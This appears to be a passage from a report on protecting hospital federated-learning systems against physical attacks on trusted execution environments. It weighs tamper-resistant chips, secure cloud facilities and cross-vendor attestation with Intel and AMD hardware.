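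Tamper-resistant packaging is another possibility. TechRadar's *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* describes AMD chips with a sensor layer that detects physical attacks and prevents startup after tampering. AMD expects samples in the second half of 2027 and warns that the chips are not tamper-proof. They are designed for specialised uses such as defence and networking equipment, and are not the server processors that hospitals would train on.

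### Moving the machine or mixing the makers

Until the hardware improves, the most practical defence against physical attacks is to keep attackers away from the machine. After WireTap, a predecessor of TEE.fail, The Hacker News (2025) relayed advice to run servers in secure premises. Chuang and colleagues report that some TEE-based services now check that a machine is in a secure cloud facility, or accept only particular processors on an approved list.

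A federation could do the same by having each hospital rent a confidential virtual machine from an outside cloud company. The hospital would still choose the data, but it could no longer open the case or replace the board's firmware. The federation would have to trust the cloud company not to help a malicious hospital, which seems easier than trusting every hospital's administrators. However, patients' data would leave the hospital, though only in encrypted form, and keeping data in place is one of the main reasons for using federated learning. Google's server-side training for Gboard involves a similar trade-off. Phone owners have no physical access to the TEEs, but Google controls them, and its behaviour is what those owners might want to check.

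Using hardware from different makers could limit the damage from a single flaw. A hospital could train once on an Intel machine and once on an AMD machine, and the server would accept the update only if both attested the same result. TEE.fail's key theft and DDRop's forged measurements concern Intel, while Fabricked and Mior concern AMD, so an attacker would need two different attacks. However, the hospital would have to do the training twice, and the two machines would have to produce identical numbers, which is difficult with floating-point arithmetic. An owner with physical access to both machines might still be able to carry out both attacks.

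On the server side, five enclaves could each calculate the average, and clients could accept only a result that at least three of them agree on. No hardware maker should supply more than two of the five, so the federation needs at least three makers. But each enclave has to see all the updates to calculate the average, so a flaw in any one maker's hardware could still expose every client's update, even though it could not change the result.
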